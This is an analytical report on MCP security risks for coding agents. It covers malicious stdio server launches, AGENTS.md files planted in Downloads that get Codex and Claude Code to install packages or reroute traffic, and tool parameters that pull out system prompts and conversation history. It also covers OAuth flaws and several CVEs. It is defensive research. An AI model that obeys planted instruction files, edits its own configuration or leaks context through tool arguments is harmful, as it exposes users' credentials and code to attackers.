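LangChain and Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour. Anthropic added that it didn't consider this a valid vulnerability, because changing the configuration file requires the user's explicit permission. It has since updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters and to make the developers who use them responsible for secure code. OX objected that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix a danger in the official software.

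Anthropic's first point is hard to dispute for a coding agent on a developer's own machine. The stdio transport is designed to start programs. The client has to start a program to find out whether it supports MCP, so it can't avoid running some commands that then fail the check. Someone who can already edit the developer's files usually has other ways to run code.

The reply fits GPT Researcher badly, because a stranger using a web page may supply the command, which then runs on someone else's computer. The owner of that computer never sees a file change to approve. The MCP project's guidance describes a related danger, in which an attacker uses a web client to reach a local proxy service and has it start arbitrary commands as stdio servers. The guidance recommends sandboxing those processes and requiring extra authorization for risky commands. OX is right that the official code makes a dangerous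 mistake easy, and the six services are good evidence that competent companies made it.

The estimate of 200,000 is much weaker, because an installation is exposed in this way only if it accepts launch settings from someone its owner doesn't trust, and most developers' own agents presumably don't.

### Whose permission?

Anthropic's defence also depends on the developer actually giving permission, and other researchers have found that this doesn't always happen. A project can include its own MCP configuration so that a team shares the same tools, which lets the repository's author add a server entry. Check Point found that a project's `.mcp.json` file could make Claude Code start a malicious server without showing the developer any warning. According to ETN, the flaw has since been fixed.

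A dialog doesn't reliably protect the developer either. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes tests by the security company Adversa AI of the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Each agent started the servers that a repository defined once the developer accepted a single prompt, with "yes" as the default. Only Gemini CLI listed the servers by name. Cursor CLI mentioned MCP in general terms, and Copilot CLI didn't mention it. Claude Code asked whether the developer trusted the folder. An earlier version of its dialog had warned that the project could run code through MCP and offered to open the folder with MCP disabled, but Anthropic removed that option.

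A developer who presses Enter has formally given permission, but many will think they are agreeing to let the agent read some files, when they are starting a stranger's program. Claude Code's official GitHub Action runs without a terminal, so the dialog never appears, and a malicious configuration file in an outside contributor's pull request can start an MCP server on the build machine. That server can reach whatever the build job can, which may include deployment keys and signing certificates. Adversa AI demonstrated the attack by sending a build machine's environment variables to an outside address.

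### When the agent writes the entry

In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security described a case in which the agent added the server, rather than the developer or the project's author. The firm's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, begins with a coding agent trying to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package, on a customer's computer. Forever's software stopped it. The instruction had come from a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file got there.

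Coding agents read AGENTS.md for a project's working instructions. Developers write these files for their own projects, but a website can also save one to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems warn people before they open a downloaded program, but not before they open a text file.

Forever then reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex. The planted file is 13 kilobytes long and looks like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the length and dull tone help, because the agent refuses a short request to install a package. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most runs used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator. The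 researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) describes how Codex added a server named "project tools" to `~/.codex/config.toml`, its configuration file for the whole machine. Sessions that the researchers later started in other folders loaded the server too. A server entry gives an attacker more chances to steal something than a command the agent runs once, because the client runs the attacker's command at the start of every session, including sessions in projects unrelated to the planted file.

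The same approach did not work on Claude Code, which the researchers found much harder to fool. They wrote a different file that presented a settings change as setup for the company's internal gateway. The change routed traffic between the agent and its model through a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. This attack did not register an MCP server, but it gave the researchers the user's login token, which they could use to take over the account.

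*AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads only after the user has worked there. The success rate of over 90% therefore applies only once the file is in place and the agent is running in that folder. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, although Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Somebody has tried the attack outside a laboratory, on one customer's computer.

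Forever doesn't expect OpenAI or Anthropic to fix this, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. It advises developers not to start agents in Downloads, to read any instruction file they did not write, and to check the agent's settings for servers they did not add. Deleting the planted file would not be enough, because the server entry is in a different folder and the client would keep launching the server.

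## What does the operator of a remote server receive and control?

A remote server doesn't start a process on the developer's machine, so its operator can't open the `.env` file, read the shell's environment or add entries to the agent's settings, as a hostile local package could. The operator receives only what the client sends. But the client sends a lot, and the operator can influence what it sends by writing the text that the model reads before deciding.

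### What the client hands over

Each call gives the operator the tool's name and arguments, the name and version of the developer's application, and the access token if the server requires a login (Section 2 shows a full request). The token belongs to an account, so the operator can put one developer's calls in order even though the July 2026 revision removed sessions. The ledger question reveals a few details of one service, but from forty questions over a week, the operator could probably work out which framework the team is moving to and which part of the service keeps failing.

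Even if the model never calls their tools, operators can also estimate when the developer started work and roughly how long the session lasted. Claude Code normally connects to its servers when a session starts. Anthropic has added a cache that postpones the connection until the model first needs the server, but it is off by default except for accounts in a gradual rollout. With servers on the July revision, Claude Code also keeps a stream open to receive changes to the tool list.

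The operator can't run code on the developer's machine unless the client has a serious flaw. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one. A server that requires a login gives the client the address of its login service, and an attacker could replace that address with a command. A client that doesn't check the address might run the command. Collecting data requires no such flaw, because the operator receives everything the client sends to the server.

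### Schemas that ask for too much

The model fills in the fields that the operator's schema defines, so the operator influences how much the model discloses. Operators often have innocent reasons for requesting more. For example, Context7's library search took only a library's name until Upstash redesigned it to also accept the developer's question. The change was meant to improve search results, but it also sends Upstash more of the developer's task.

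A dishonest operator can ask for much more. Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, reported a test by the security company HiddenLayer on a tool that adds two numbers. The researchers gave the tool an unnecessary parameter and named it after the information they wanted. Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, filled it in. Depending on the name, the value contained the conversation so far, the model's reasoning, or the system prompt (the application's standing instructions to the model). Two longer names exposed the inputs and the outputs of every earlier tool call in the session, including calls to other servers. In a coding agent, those outputs could include source files.

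HiddenLayer's tool then posted the values to an outside address. The operator of a remote server could skip that step, because the server receives the values as ordinary arguments.

Pearcy gives no success rate and warns that the model doesn't respond the same way each time. The values seem to have been real, since the system prompt closely resembled versions already public. Pearcy mainly advises client developers to block any tool that has parameters its own code never uses. That is hard to do with a remote server, because the client receives the tool's schema but not its code.

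*How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a variant of the attack that is harder to notice. The request sits in the tool's description and takes effect only when the user types a trigger phrase, so the tool behaves normally the rest of the time. The security firm points out that an attacker could choose triggers that tend to appear near valuable data, such as the format of an API key or an internal project name.

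Two weeks after Pearcy's post, *Beyond MCP* (McCauley, Kan and Bonner, 2025) tested HiddenLayer's idea on GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3 and the code editor Cursor. All of them disclosed their system prompts. But the researchers typed a fake tool definition into the user's prompt instead of serving it from an MCP server, and they were trying to get system prompts and tool definitions, not conversations. The tests show that the models of mid-2025 would readily fill in such a field, but not that a server's operator could have obtained a Cursor user's conversation.

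Coding agents now run on much newer models, and nobody appears to have published results from repeating these tests on them, so the current success rate is unknown. OpenAI still warns, in a guide whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, that a malicious server can take anything that enters the model's context. By default, OpenAI's API asks for approval before it shares data with a remote server, and OpenAI recommends reviewing all of that data and perhaps logging it.

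Clients can also limit how much of the operator's text the model reads. OpenAI's API lets a developer import only selected tools from a server. By default, Claude Code gives the model the names of a server's tools and lets it search for the ones it needs. But names can also mislead the model. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a malicious server called `official-paypal-server`, which a model might choose over the genuine `paypal-mcp-server`.

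### What happens to the data after that

Some companies have a zero-data-retention agreement with their model provider, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering. The agreement binds only the provider. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it doesn't cover data that third-party tools and integrations process, and Anthropic's separate arrangement for Claude Code on its Enterprise plan covers only calls to the model. In the ledger example, Anthropic would discard the conversation, but the documentation server's operator could keep the question, including the host name.

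Customers can also lose the protection on Anthropic's side. When a request uses the MCP connector in Anthropic's API, Anthropic's own computers connect to the remote server. Data that passes through the connector falls under Anthropic's standard retention policy, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. Customers whose accounts are set up for US health-privacy rules get an error if a request includes the connector. Anthropic tells zero-retention customers not to count on such a block, so their requests may go through.

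OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may include prompts and responses, and customers need OpenAI's approval for an exemption. Like Anthropic, OpenAI treats MCP servers as third-party services with their own terms.

Those terms differ a lot. Context7 is a typical server for a coding agent. OpusDNS's *Data handling* covers a more specialised one run by a domain-name company.

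| | Context7 | OpusDNS |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of requests | Stores queries anonymously for benchmarking, except for Enterprise customers | The MCP server stores none |
| Other records | API logs for 30 days | Calls appear in the account's request history |
| Other companies that receive data | Providers of the language models that rank its results | None |

OpusDNS's terms are probably much stricter. Its MCP server stores only a marker that prevents anyone from using the same approval twice, and the marker expires within minutes. But the server passes each call to OpusDNS's ordinary API, which is the source of the request history. A promise that an MCP server stores nothing may therefore not cover the systems behind it, so a developer has to check the terms for both.

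Context7's contract is broader than its privacy page suggests. Upstash defines a customer's "Input" as prompts, queries, library names and other submitted information, and it counts AI assistants among the customer's authorised users. The contract therefore treats a query as submitted by the customer even if the model wrote it and no person read it.

The operator's suppliers may handle the data too, and users sometimes find out about them by accident. Asana (2025), which makes project-management software, reported that about 100 users of its MCP server got errors or couldn't reach it over three hours on 18 November 2025. The cause was an outage at Cloudflare. Nothing leaked, but the incident showed users that the server relies on Cloudflare's storage service.

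### Asana's server mixed up its customers

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug could show one customer's data to MCP users at other companies. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, the bug had probably been there since the release. Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug and notified customers on 16 June. It found no sign of an attack, and nothing indicated that anyone had viewed another company's data.

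Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) reports that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task details, comments, project information and uploaded files, limited to what an MCP user had permission to see.

The affected customers could hardly have prevented this leak. Their own calls had ordinary arguments and went to the right company, so an approval prompt would have shown nothing odd. But the server could return their data in its results to someone else's agent, which would then have added the data to its conversation. If that agent used a hosted model, the model provider would have received the data too. Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. A customer can easily delete a saved file, but can't delete text from a model provider's logs without the provider's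 help.

Asana already held all this data before it offered an MCP server. The server added another place where the company had to keep each customer's data separate, and for about five weeks it may have failed to do so. A local program that called Asana's ordinary API with the developer's own token would have avoided this bug, though not a similar one in the API itself.

Customers who wanted to know whether their data had been exposed had to request logs from Asana. A company can also keep its own record of what its agents send and receive. OpenAI's API, for example, returns the arguments and result of each remote MCP call to the developer. Such a record would help a company find other people's data in the results it received, but it couldn't show where the company's own data had gone.

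Asana also reset every connection, so users had to reconnect manually after the server came back on 17 June, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). Each company could then reconsider whether to use the server.

### A flaw at the hosting company

Asana wrote its server and also operates it. Authors with fewer resources often use a hosting platform, where one mistake can expose the users of many unrelated servers. Smithery, an online registry of MCP servers, builds an author's source code from GitHub and runs it for them. GitGuardian, a company that specialises in leaked credentials, found a serious flaw in this process in June 2025 and published the details that October.

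Each author supplies a configuration file that tells Smithery which folder to build from, but Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside the author's repository. GitGuardian's researchers specified the folder above the repository, which was the home directory of the account that ran the builds. Their build instructions could then copy files from that directory and send them out.

One of the files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran its hosted servers. The token was in the settings for storing finished builds, but it also let its holder run commands on the machines in Smithery's account. The account had 3,243 apps, most of which were hosted MCP servers and some of which were parts of Smithery's own service.

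To show what an attacker could do, the researchers ran a command on one hosted server, where they had full administrator rights, and recorded its incoming traffic. A client's request contained a key for the Brave search service. HTTPS didn't protect the key because the request had been decrypted before it reached the server.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token on 14 June and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. The token could reach more than 3,000 servers, but the researchers captured traffic from only one.

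Reading the server's source code on GitHub and finding it harmless, or having good reason to trust its author, would not have protected the developer's Brave key. In a separate post, GitGuardian warns that a remote server's owner and its hosting provider may be different companies and that both may receive the credentials in the server's configuration. If the developer had run the same code locally, neither Smithery nor Fly.io would have received the key, but the author's code would have run under the developer's account, with the risks that Section 3 describes.

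Attackers target concentrations of credentials like this one. GitGuardian compares the flaw to the 2025 attack on Salesloft, a sales-software company, in which attackers exploited how the company stored OAuth credentials for its customers' systems.

### An audit of servers that anyone can call

*Exposed by Design* (also cited in Section 1) goes beyond single cases like Asana and Smithery, and is the broadest attempt to test remote servers by calling them. In July 2026 its author, Nicolás Padilla, confirmed 640 servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them in full. His software sent each server unusual inputs and looked for signs of a flaw, such as a response much longer or slower than normal. He then checked the strongest findings by hand. This work led to 68 security advisories, of which 19 were public when he wrote and 49 were still confidential to give maintainers time to fix the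 flaws.

Padilla describes three cases in detail, two of them ordinary web flaws. In one, a document-search tool passed its query unchecked to a database, so a stranger could have retrieved records that the search wasn't meant to return. In the other, a tool for fetching web pages could reach the cloud provider's metadata service (Section 3). Padilla inferred this because the request took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 for a normal one, and retrieved no credentials. In the third case, which is specific to language models, the server copied users' text unchecked into its model's prompt, so a user could insert new instructions.

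The attacker in this audit is a stranger who breaks into the server, and the developer who uses it is a bystander. The developer's losses depend on what data the operator has kept. If a documentation server logs its queries, an attacker who gains control of it could read the name of the ledger database in the logs.

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. At one point he calls them unauthenticated, but some used fixed tokens or API keys instead. He says he tested only servers that could be reached without logging in, which partly explains the high share. He also reports 687 tools that appear to run shell commands without requiring a login. He identified them largely by their names and descriptions, and some may run in containers meant for that purpose. Any that do run shell commands without a login would let a stranger take over the operator's machine, or at least the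 part of it that runs the server.

The sample isn't much like the servers of large vendors. Asana's current server requires an Asana account, which would have kept it out of the tests, and Padilla notes that most of the authors he dealt with were individual developers. His findings justify caution about a free server from an unknown author on a cheap hosting platform, but they are weak evidence about Asana or Figma. There is some overlap, because companies also run open documentation servers, such as OpenAI's, which needs no login. Those servers usually hold public text, though, and the sensitive part is the developer's query.

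One person did all the manual checking, and Padilla himself asks for independent replication. He has published his software, so others can try.

### The case for running the server oneself

HashiCorp recommends running its Vault MCP server on the user's own machine, where it uses stdio by default. Anyone who hosts it remotely should add security controls to the application and the network, and HashiCorp requires a valid certificate so that traffic is encrypted.

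Vault stores passwords and keys, and a company that runs Vault itself already holds its own secrets. If an outside company ran the MCP server, that company would receive a Vault token and every secret the agent read or wrote, and would add nothing that the local program can't do. HashiCorp also lists a risk specific to remote servers, that the operator can change a tool after the user has approved it.

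Besides advising users to run the server locally, HashiCorp tells them not to give it a root token or one they share with others. It says each person should create their own token with limited permissions, and those who don't want the agent to create, edit or remove secrets should leave privileged operations turned off. These limits matter with a local server too, because it will carry out whatever calls the model makes.

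The case for running a server locally is weaker when the data has to reach an outside company anyway. A local Asana server still sends every request to Asana, and Context7's local package still sends every query to Upstash. The developer avoids the vendor's shared MCP server and any separate hosting company, but must run a program with the developer's own privileges. If the vendor already holds the data and has a competent security team, its hosted server may well be safer. For a database, an internal wiki or a secrets store, running the server locally is usually better if someone has checked the code.

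A company can also host the server on its own network, so that the arguments stay in-house and developers don't have to install the code on their laptops. If the model provider's service needs to connect to the server, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tunnels that reach a private MCP server without opening it to the internet. The results still go to the model provider, and Anthropic's tunnels, like its MCP connector, aren't covered by its zero-retention agreements. A secret that the agent reads from Vault through such a tunnel would leave the company's network even though the company runs both Vault and the MCP server.

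## What does OAuth protect, and what does it leave open?

A company that puts an MCP server on a network has to control who can call it, and developers need to log in without giving the agent their passwords. MCP uses OAuth for both. OAuth is the standard behind the web pages where users decide whether an application may access their account. It gives the application a token with limited rights instead of the password.

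OAuth controls who may call the server and with what rights, but it does not limit what the model writes into the arguments of a call or what the operator does with them. A hostile operator can set up OAuth as easily as an honest one, so a login page is no evidence that a server is safe.

### The login, step by step

Suppose the developer adds a hosted issue tracker, `https://mcp.tracker.example`, to the agent's configuration. Besides the client, the MCP server and the developer's browser, the login involves an authorization server, which logs the developer in and issues tokens. The tracker company may run that server itself or use another company's. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence:

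1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the HTTP status 401. A header in the reply usually gives the address of a metadata document, and it may list the permissions the client needs, which OAuth calls scopes (here perhaps `issues:read`).
2. The client fetches the document, which names at least one authorization server.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which lists the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens.
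4. The client identifies itself to the authorization server.
5. The client opens the login page in the browser. Its request names the MCP server it wants to call, the scopes, and a scrambled form of a secret that the client has just generated. The developer logs in and approves.
6. The authorization server sends the browser back to an address that belongs to the client, often on localhost, with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token.
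7. The client repeats its first request with the token, and attaches the token to every later one.

The secret in steps 5 and 6 is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't redeem it without the secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't show support for PKCE.

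The client also has to check that it is talking to the right authorization server. The metadata in step 3 contains an issuer name, which must match the address the client started from. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client must reject a document on an attacker's domain that names a legitimate company as its issuer. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July 2026 revision added a similar check in step 6, because a client with several servers could otherwise send a code from a legitimate authorization server to an attacker's. This check is incomplete for now, because authorization servers are only encouraged to include their name in the reply. If the name is missing and the server has never announced that it sends one, the client proceeds anyway.

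Step 4 was awkward for MCP because a coding agent and a server usually have no prior relationship. Many servers solved this with dynamic client registration, which lets any program request a client ID on the spot. The July revision deprecated that method. When there is no prior relationship, the preferred method is now a client ID metadata document, a small file on the website of the company that makes the agent. The file's web address serves as the client ID, and the file lists the application's name and the addresses to which the authorization server may return codes. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) ranks this method below an ID that the two companies have arranged in advance and above dynamic registration.

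Under the Model Context Protocol proposal for metadata documents, trust in an agent depends on its maker's domain. This works less well for programs on a laptop. If the return address is on localhost, another program on the same machine can present a well-known agent's ID and wait for the authorization code. The document can't prevent this, so authorization servers must show the developer the host name of the return address, and should add a warning if it is only localhost.

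### Why a token should work at only one server

The client names the MCP server in step 5 so that the authorization server can issue a token for that server alone. The MCP server must then reject tokens issued for any other service.

Suppose the tracker ignored this rule and accepted any token from a login provider that many companies share. The developer has also used that provider to log in to a documentation server whose operator is dishonest. The operator receives the developer's token with every call, and could present it to the tracker and read the company's issues. When both servers follow the rule, the tracker rejects the stolen token. The client names the server when it requests a token, but this limits the token to that server only if the authorization server supports it. The specification requires clients to include the name even where it doesn't. A tracker whose provider ignores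 the name needs another way to verify that a token was meant for it.

The specification also forbids "token passthrough", where an MCP server forwards a token meant for another service, such as GitHub, to that service's API. The Model Context Protocol security guidance gives several reasons. The MCP server may not be able to tell its clients apart. The API's logs may show the calls as coming from someone other than the server that forwarded them, which makes an incident hard to reconstruct. A thief with a stolen token could also use the server to take data out. An MCP server that calls another company's API therefore has to get its own token from that company.

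This leaves the server holding access to other people's accounts, which creates the confused-deputy problem: an attacker tricks a program into using its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. In the guidance's example, an MCP server connects its users to an outside service and uses one fixed client ID there for all of them. The attack goes like this:

1. The developer logs in normally. The outside service stores a cookie in the browser, which records that the developer has approved the MCP server's ID.
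2. The attacker registers a client with the MCP server, with a return address on the attacker's own domain, and sends the developer a link.
3. The developer clicks. The outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent page, and the MCP server sends a code to the attacker's address.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the MCP server as the developer.

The developer approved access once, for a different client, and wasn't asked the second time. To prevent this, the MCP server must show its own consent page for each new client before it redirects the browser. A developer can't inspect the code that does this on a hosted server, but a login that finishes without asking anything is a reason to be suspicious.

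### A valid token and a leaking argument

Even if a server does all of this correctly, the agent can still leak company information to it when handling the ledger question from Section 2. The agent calls `search_docs` with the error message, which includes `ledger-db.corp.example`. The server checks that the token is current, belongs to the developer, was issued for this server and has a scope that covers searching. These checks only concern the caller, so the server accepts the call and its operator learns the name of the company's database host.

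OAuth scopes restrict what the server will do for the client, for instance letting it read issues but not delete them. Like the read-only hint in Section 2, a read-only scope doesn't stop the agent from sending text out. A narrow scope does limit how much private data the agent can fetch through the server and bring into the conversation, which is especially useful if someone hijacks the agent.

A token's scopes also tend to grow. If a call needs more rights than the token has, the server can return a 403 status and a list of the missing scopes. The client then requests a new token covering both the old and new scopes. This lets an agent start with little access, but after a few weeks of ordinary work the developer may have approved a fairly broad token one step at a time.

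Checking the content of calls takes a separate mechanism. In August 2025, GitHub's MCP server began scanning tool calls for secrets, at first only in calls involving public repositories (GitHub, 2025). GitHub warned that the scanning would not stop leaks of data that isn't a secret, so the ledger host name would presumably pass. GitHub also reads values from incoming requests on its own side, for logging and secret scanning (GitHub, 2026). The scan can therefore keep a password out of a public issue, but only after GitHub has received the password.

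### GitHub's server, run both ways

Under the specification, implementations that use stdio should not follow this login and should take credentials from the environment instead. That makes sense because the client starts the process and no other client is connected to it. The server may still need a credential for any service it calls.

Developers can run GitHub's MCP server locally or connect to a hosted copy, and they authenticate differently for each. For the local version, according to GitHub's README (2026), the developer creates a personal access token, a string that gives anyone who holds it the GitHub account permissions the developer chose. The client starts the server in a container and passes it the token in an environment variable. For the hosted version, the developer enters an address on GitHub's domain and logs in through the browser.

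| | Local, with a personal access token | Hosted, with OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the permissions | The developer, when creating the token | The client requests them and the developer approves |
| Where the credential sits | An environment variable, often loaded from a file | The client's own storage |
| How long it lasts | Until it expires or the developer revokes it | A short time, with automatic renewal |
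| Who receives the tool call | The local process, which then calls GitHub's API | GitHub |
| Who ends up with the arguments | GitHub | GitHub |

When GitHub (2025) released the hosted server for general use, it called OAuth more secure than personal access tokens because the credentials are short-lived and renew automatically. That is right about credential theft. A personal access token in a `.env` file may work for months after someone copies it, and other local servers can usually read that file. The README suggests such a file, and says that some applications, such as Windsurf, require the token itself in their configuration. OAuth doesn't remove this risk entirely, because the client also has to store its tokens on the machine.

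The comparison is less one-sided for permissions. GitHub's guide to the hosted server lists managing tokens by hand as a drawback of the local version and says that with OAuth the scopes are "handled for you". But a developer who creates a token by hand can also decide what it covers. A fine-grained token can be restricted to a single repository, which may well be narrower than what an application requests by default.

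GitHub's older scopes are coarse. In the README's tool list, looking up a workflow run and starting one both require the `repo` scope. The server has a read-only mode that leaves out every tool that writes, so the model can't start a workflow by mistake. But the token keeps its full rights, and a program that copied it from the environment could use them.

The server also handles each kind of credential differently. According to a GitHub changelog entry (2026), it looks up the scopes of an older "classic" token at startup and hides the tools that the token can't use. With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to reject calls the token doesn't permit. With OAuth on the hosted server, it requests more scopes when a call needs them. Hiding a tool keeps the model from trying it, but in all three cases the credential sets the limit on access.

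GitHub's hosted and local MCP servers can now each use OAuth or a personal access token. The hosted server accepts a token in a header, and the local stdio server can ask the client to show the user a web address for logging in. Anthropic includes a copy of GitHub's server in Claude Desktop. Organisations can run it as a local process and have users sign in through OAuth, so they don't need to hand out personal access tokens. This is consistent with the specification's advice on stdio because the login takes place between the local server and GitHub, not between the client and the server. Companies that run GitHub Enterprise Server on their own machines have no hosted MCP server and must use the local one.

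### The client follows addresses that the server picks

Discovery, in which the server declares in a fixed place which authorization servers it trusts, protects the login only if the server is honest. The Agentic AI Foundation, in a walk-through of the login, presents it as a protection because the agent doesn't have to guess which authorization server to use and nobody can trick it into using the wrong one. But a hostile server writes its own discovery document, and the client reads it and acts on it before the developer has logged in or the model has called a tool.

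A malicious server can supply an address in the refusal header, more in its metadata document and, if it also runs the authorization server, the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens. Any of these could point to something the client can reach but the attacker can't, such as a router's administration page, a database on localhost or the cloud metadata service described in Section 3. The client then sends the request from inside the company's firewall. The attacker may learn something from the response if the client includes it in an error message or a later step of the login. The attacker may also do damage without seeing the response, because the client sends a POST request to the token address, and an internal service might treat that as a command to change something.

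The issuer check does not help here, because it compares a document with the address it came from, and a hostile operator can make those match. The client also runs the check after it has fetched the document.

The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that clients insist on HTTPS for these addresses, block private and reserved network ranges, and apply the same rules to redirects. DNS rebinding (Section 1) can still get past an address check, so the guidance suggests combining measures. It requires clients to deal with the problem only if they run on a server. For a coding agent on a laptop, these measures are only recommendations, even though a laptop on the company network can often reach many internal services.

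The server's choice also determines which login page opens in the developer's browser. A hostile server could open an imitation of a familiar page, and a developer who typed a GitHub password there would give away much more than a token. The main precaution at this step is checking the domain name before logging in.

### CVE-2025-6514: a login address that ran commands

In July 2025, researchers reported that mcp-remote, a widely used bridge, had the client flaw mentioned in Section 4, which lets a server put a command where its login address should be. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) calls it the first real-world case in which connecting to an untrusted remote MCP server led to full remote code execution on the client's machine. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

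When the application starts, it launches the bridge, which sends a first request to the remote server. The hostile server refuses it, as any server that needs a login would. The bridge asks for the login metadata, and the server returns a document that looks normal, including support for PKCE, except that the login address contains a command. The bridge registers itself and tries to open the address in a browser. On Windows, the library it uses for this hands the address to PowerShell, which runs the command before the developer has logged in or the model has called a tool.

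JFrog's researchers got full control over the command on Windows. On macOS and Linux they could start existing programs but had little control over the options, though they thought more might be possible with further work. They say the attack also works without a hostile server if the developer connects over plain HTTP, because an attacker on the same local network can intercept the traffic and insert the malicious address. JFrog considers this likely inside companies, where people tend to trust servers on their own network.

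The mcp-remote fault affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16. The CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) recorded no known exploitation on the day it was published, but that is weak evidence about the months that followed.

Requiring HTTPS would have stopped the most powerful form of the attack, which relied on a made-up URL scheme. It probably would not have stopped a weaker form, in which the researchers hid a program's name inside an ordinary-looking web address. The bridge should not have passed untrusted text to a program that runs commands. Because a bridge runs under the developer's account, a remote operator who exploits a fault like this gains all the access that Section 3 describes for a local server. By the time JFrog published, Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Desktop had begun to connect to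 remote servers directly, without a bridge, but JFrog warns that similar faults could turn up in other clients.

### How well do operators implement the login?

Zhou and colleagues confirmed 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.6%) let anyone use their tools, 2,312 (29.0%) relied on a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.5%) used OAuth. About 70% therefore lacked OAuth, compared with 91.8% in Padilla's narrower sample (Section 4).

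The open servers were mostly less alarming than their share suggests. The researchers checked a random selection, without saying how many, and found mainly tests and demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had accidentally put online without a login. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

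They then tested the OAuth logins. They used GitHub Copilot in VS Code as the client, recorded its traffic, and wrote software that pieced together each login from the separate requests. Some flaws were visible in the recording. To find others, the software altered a request, for example by removing the PKCE values, and checked whether the server still accepted it. The researchers checked all 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325. All 119 servers they tested had at least one flaw.

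| Flaw | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Registration accepts any return address from anyone | 114 |
| Login works without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| Login accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 |
| Login accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Server requires PKCE from the client but doesn't use it with the outside service | 12 |
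| Attacker can alter the return address hidden in the outside service's login | 7 |
| One-time code works more than once | 6 |
| Value that ties the reply to the request is missing or predictable | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which has little effect on the overall results.

The top flaw is nearly the same thing as open dynamic registration, and the study covered only servers that offered it. An attacker registers a client with a return address on their own domain and sends the developer a login link. If the developer approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker. PKCE doesn't help here, because the attacker created the link and knows the secret. The developer can stop the attack only by noticing a strange return address on the consent page, and 72 of the servers didn't show one.

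One affected server gives AI coding tools access to a company's application errors. Anyone who took over a developer's session on that server could read error messages containing names like `ledger-db.corp.example`, even if the agent made no calls. The researchers did not take over real accounts, and they confirmed the full attacks only in controlled environments. Their reports led to nine CVE entries.

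The study found a flaw in every server it tested, but those 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers. They came from the 1,118 that offered dynamic registration, after removing duplicates, servers that failed to connect, and 316 that restricted access to a company's own users. That last group probably included the most carefully run servers. The study also assumes that the MCP server's operator is honest and that nobody has broken into the server, so it measures how well the logins keep strangers out.

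The tests predate the July 2026 revision, which discourages new servers from using dynamic registration. Operators who switch to client ID metadata documents would remove the most common flaw, because the authorization server has to check the return address against the file on the client's website. But the MCP project keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so operators have no urgent need to switch, and dynamic registration will probably remain common well into 2027.

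## What can a hijacked agent leak through an honest server?

An attacker who can't get past a server's login can still write text that the agent will read. If that text hijacks the agent, the attacker can use every tool and token the developer has given the agent, without the malicious server code that Section 3 describes.

To leak private data, a hijacked agent has to get the data and put it somewhere the attacker can read. Local servers more often supply the data, and remote servers more often provide the place to put it, though either kind can do both.

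### A Git tool that opens private keys

Anthropic's reference Git server, `mcp-server-git`, is a local server with tools that show a repository's history, stage changes and compare versions. A developer can start it with the `--repository` setting, which names the one repository it should work on. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, reports that the server never checked the path in a tool call against this setting. Cyata found two more flaws in the server.

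| Flaw | What the server failed to check | What an attacker could do | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where `git_init` creates a repository | Turn any folder into a repository and read its files with the other Git tools | 2025.9.25, which removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether text meant for Git is really a command option | Overwrite files | 2025.12.17 |
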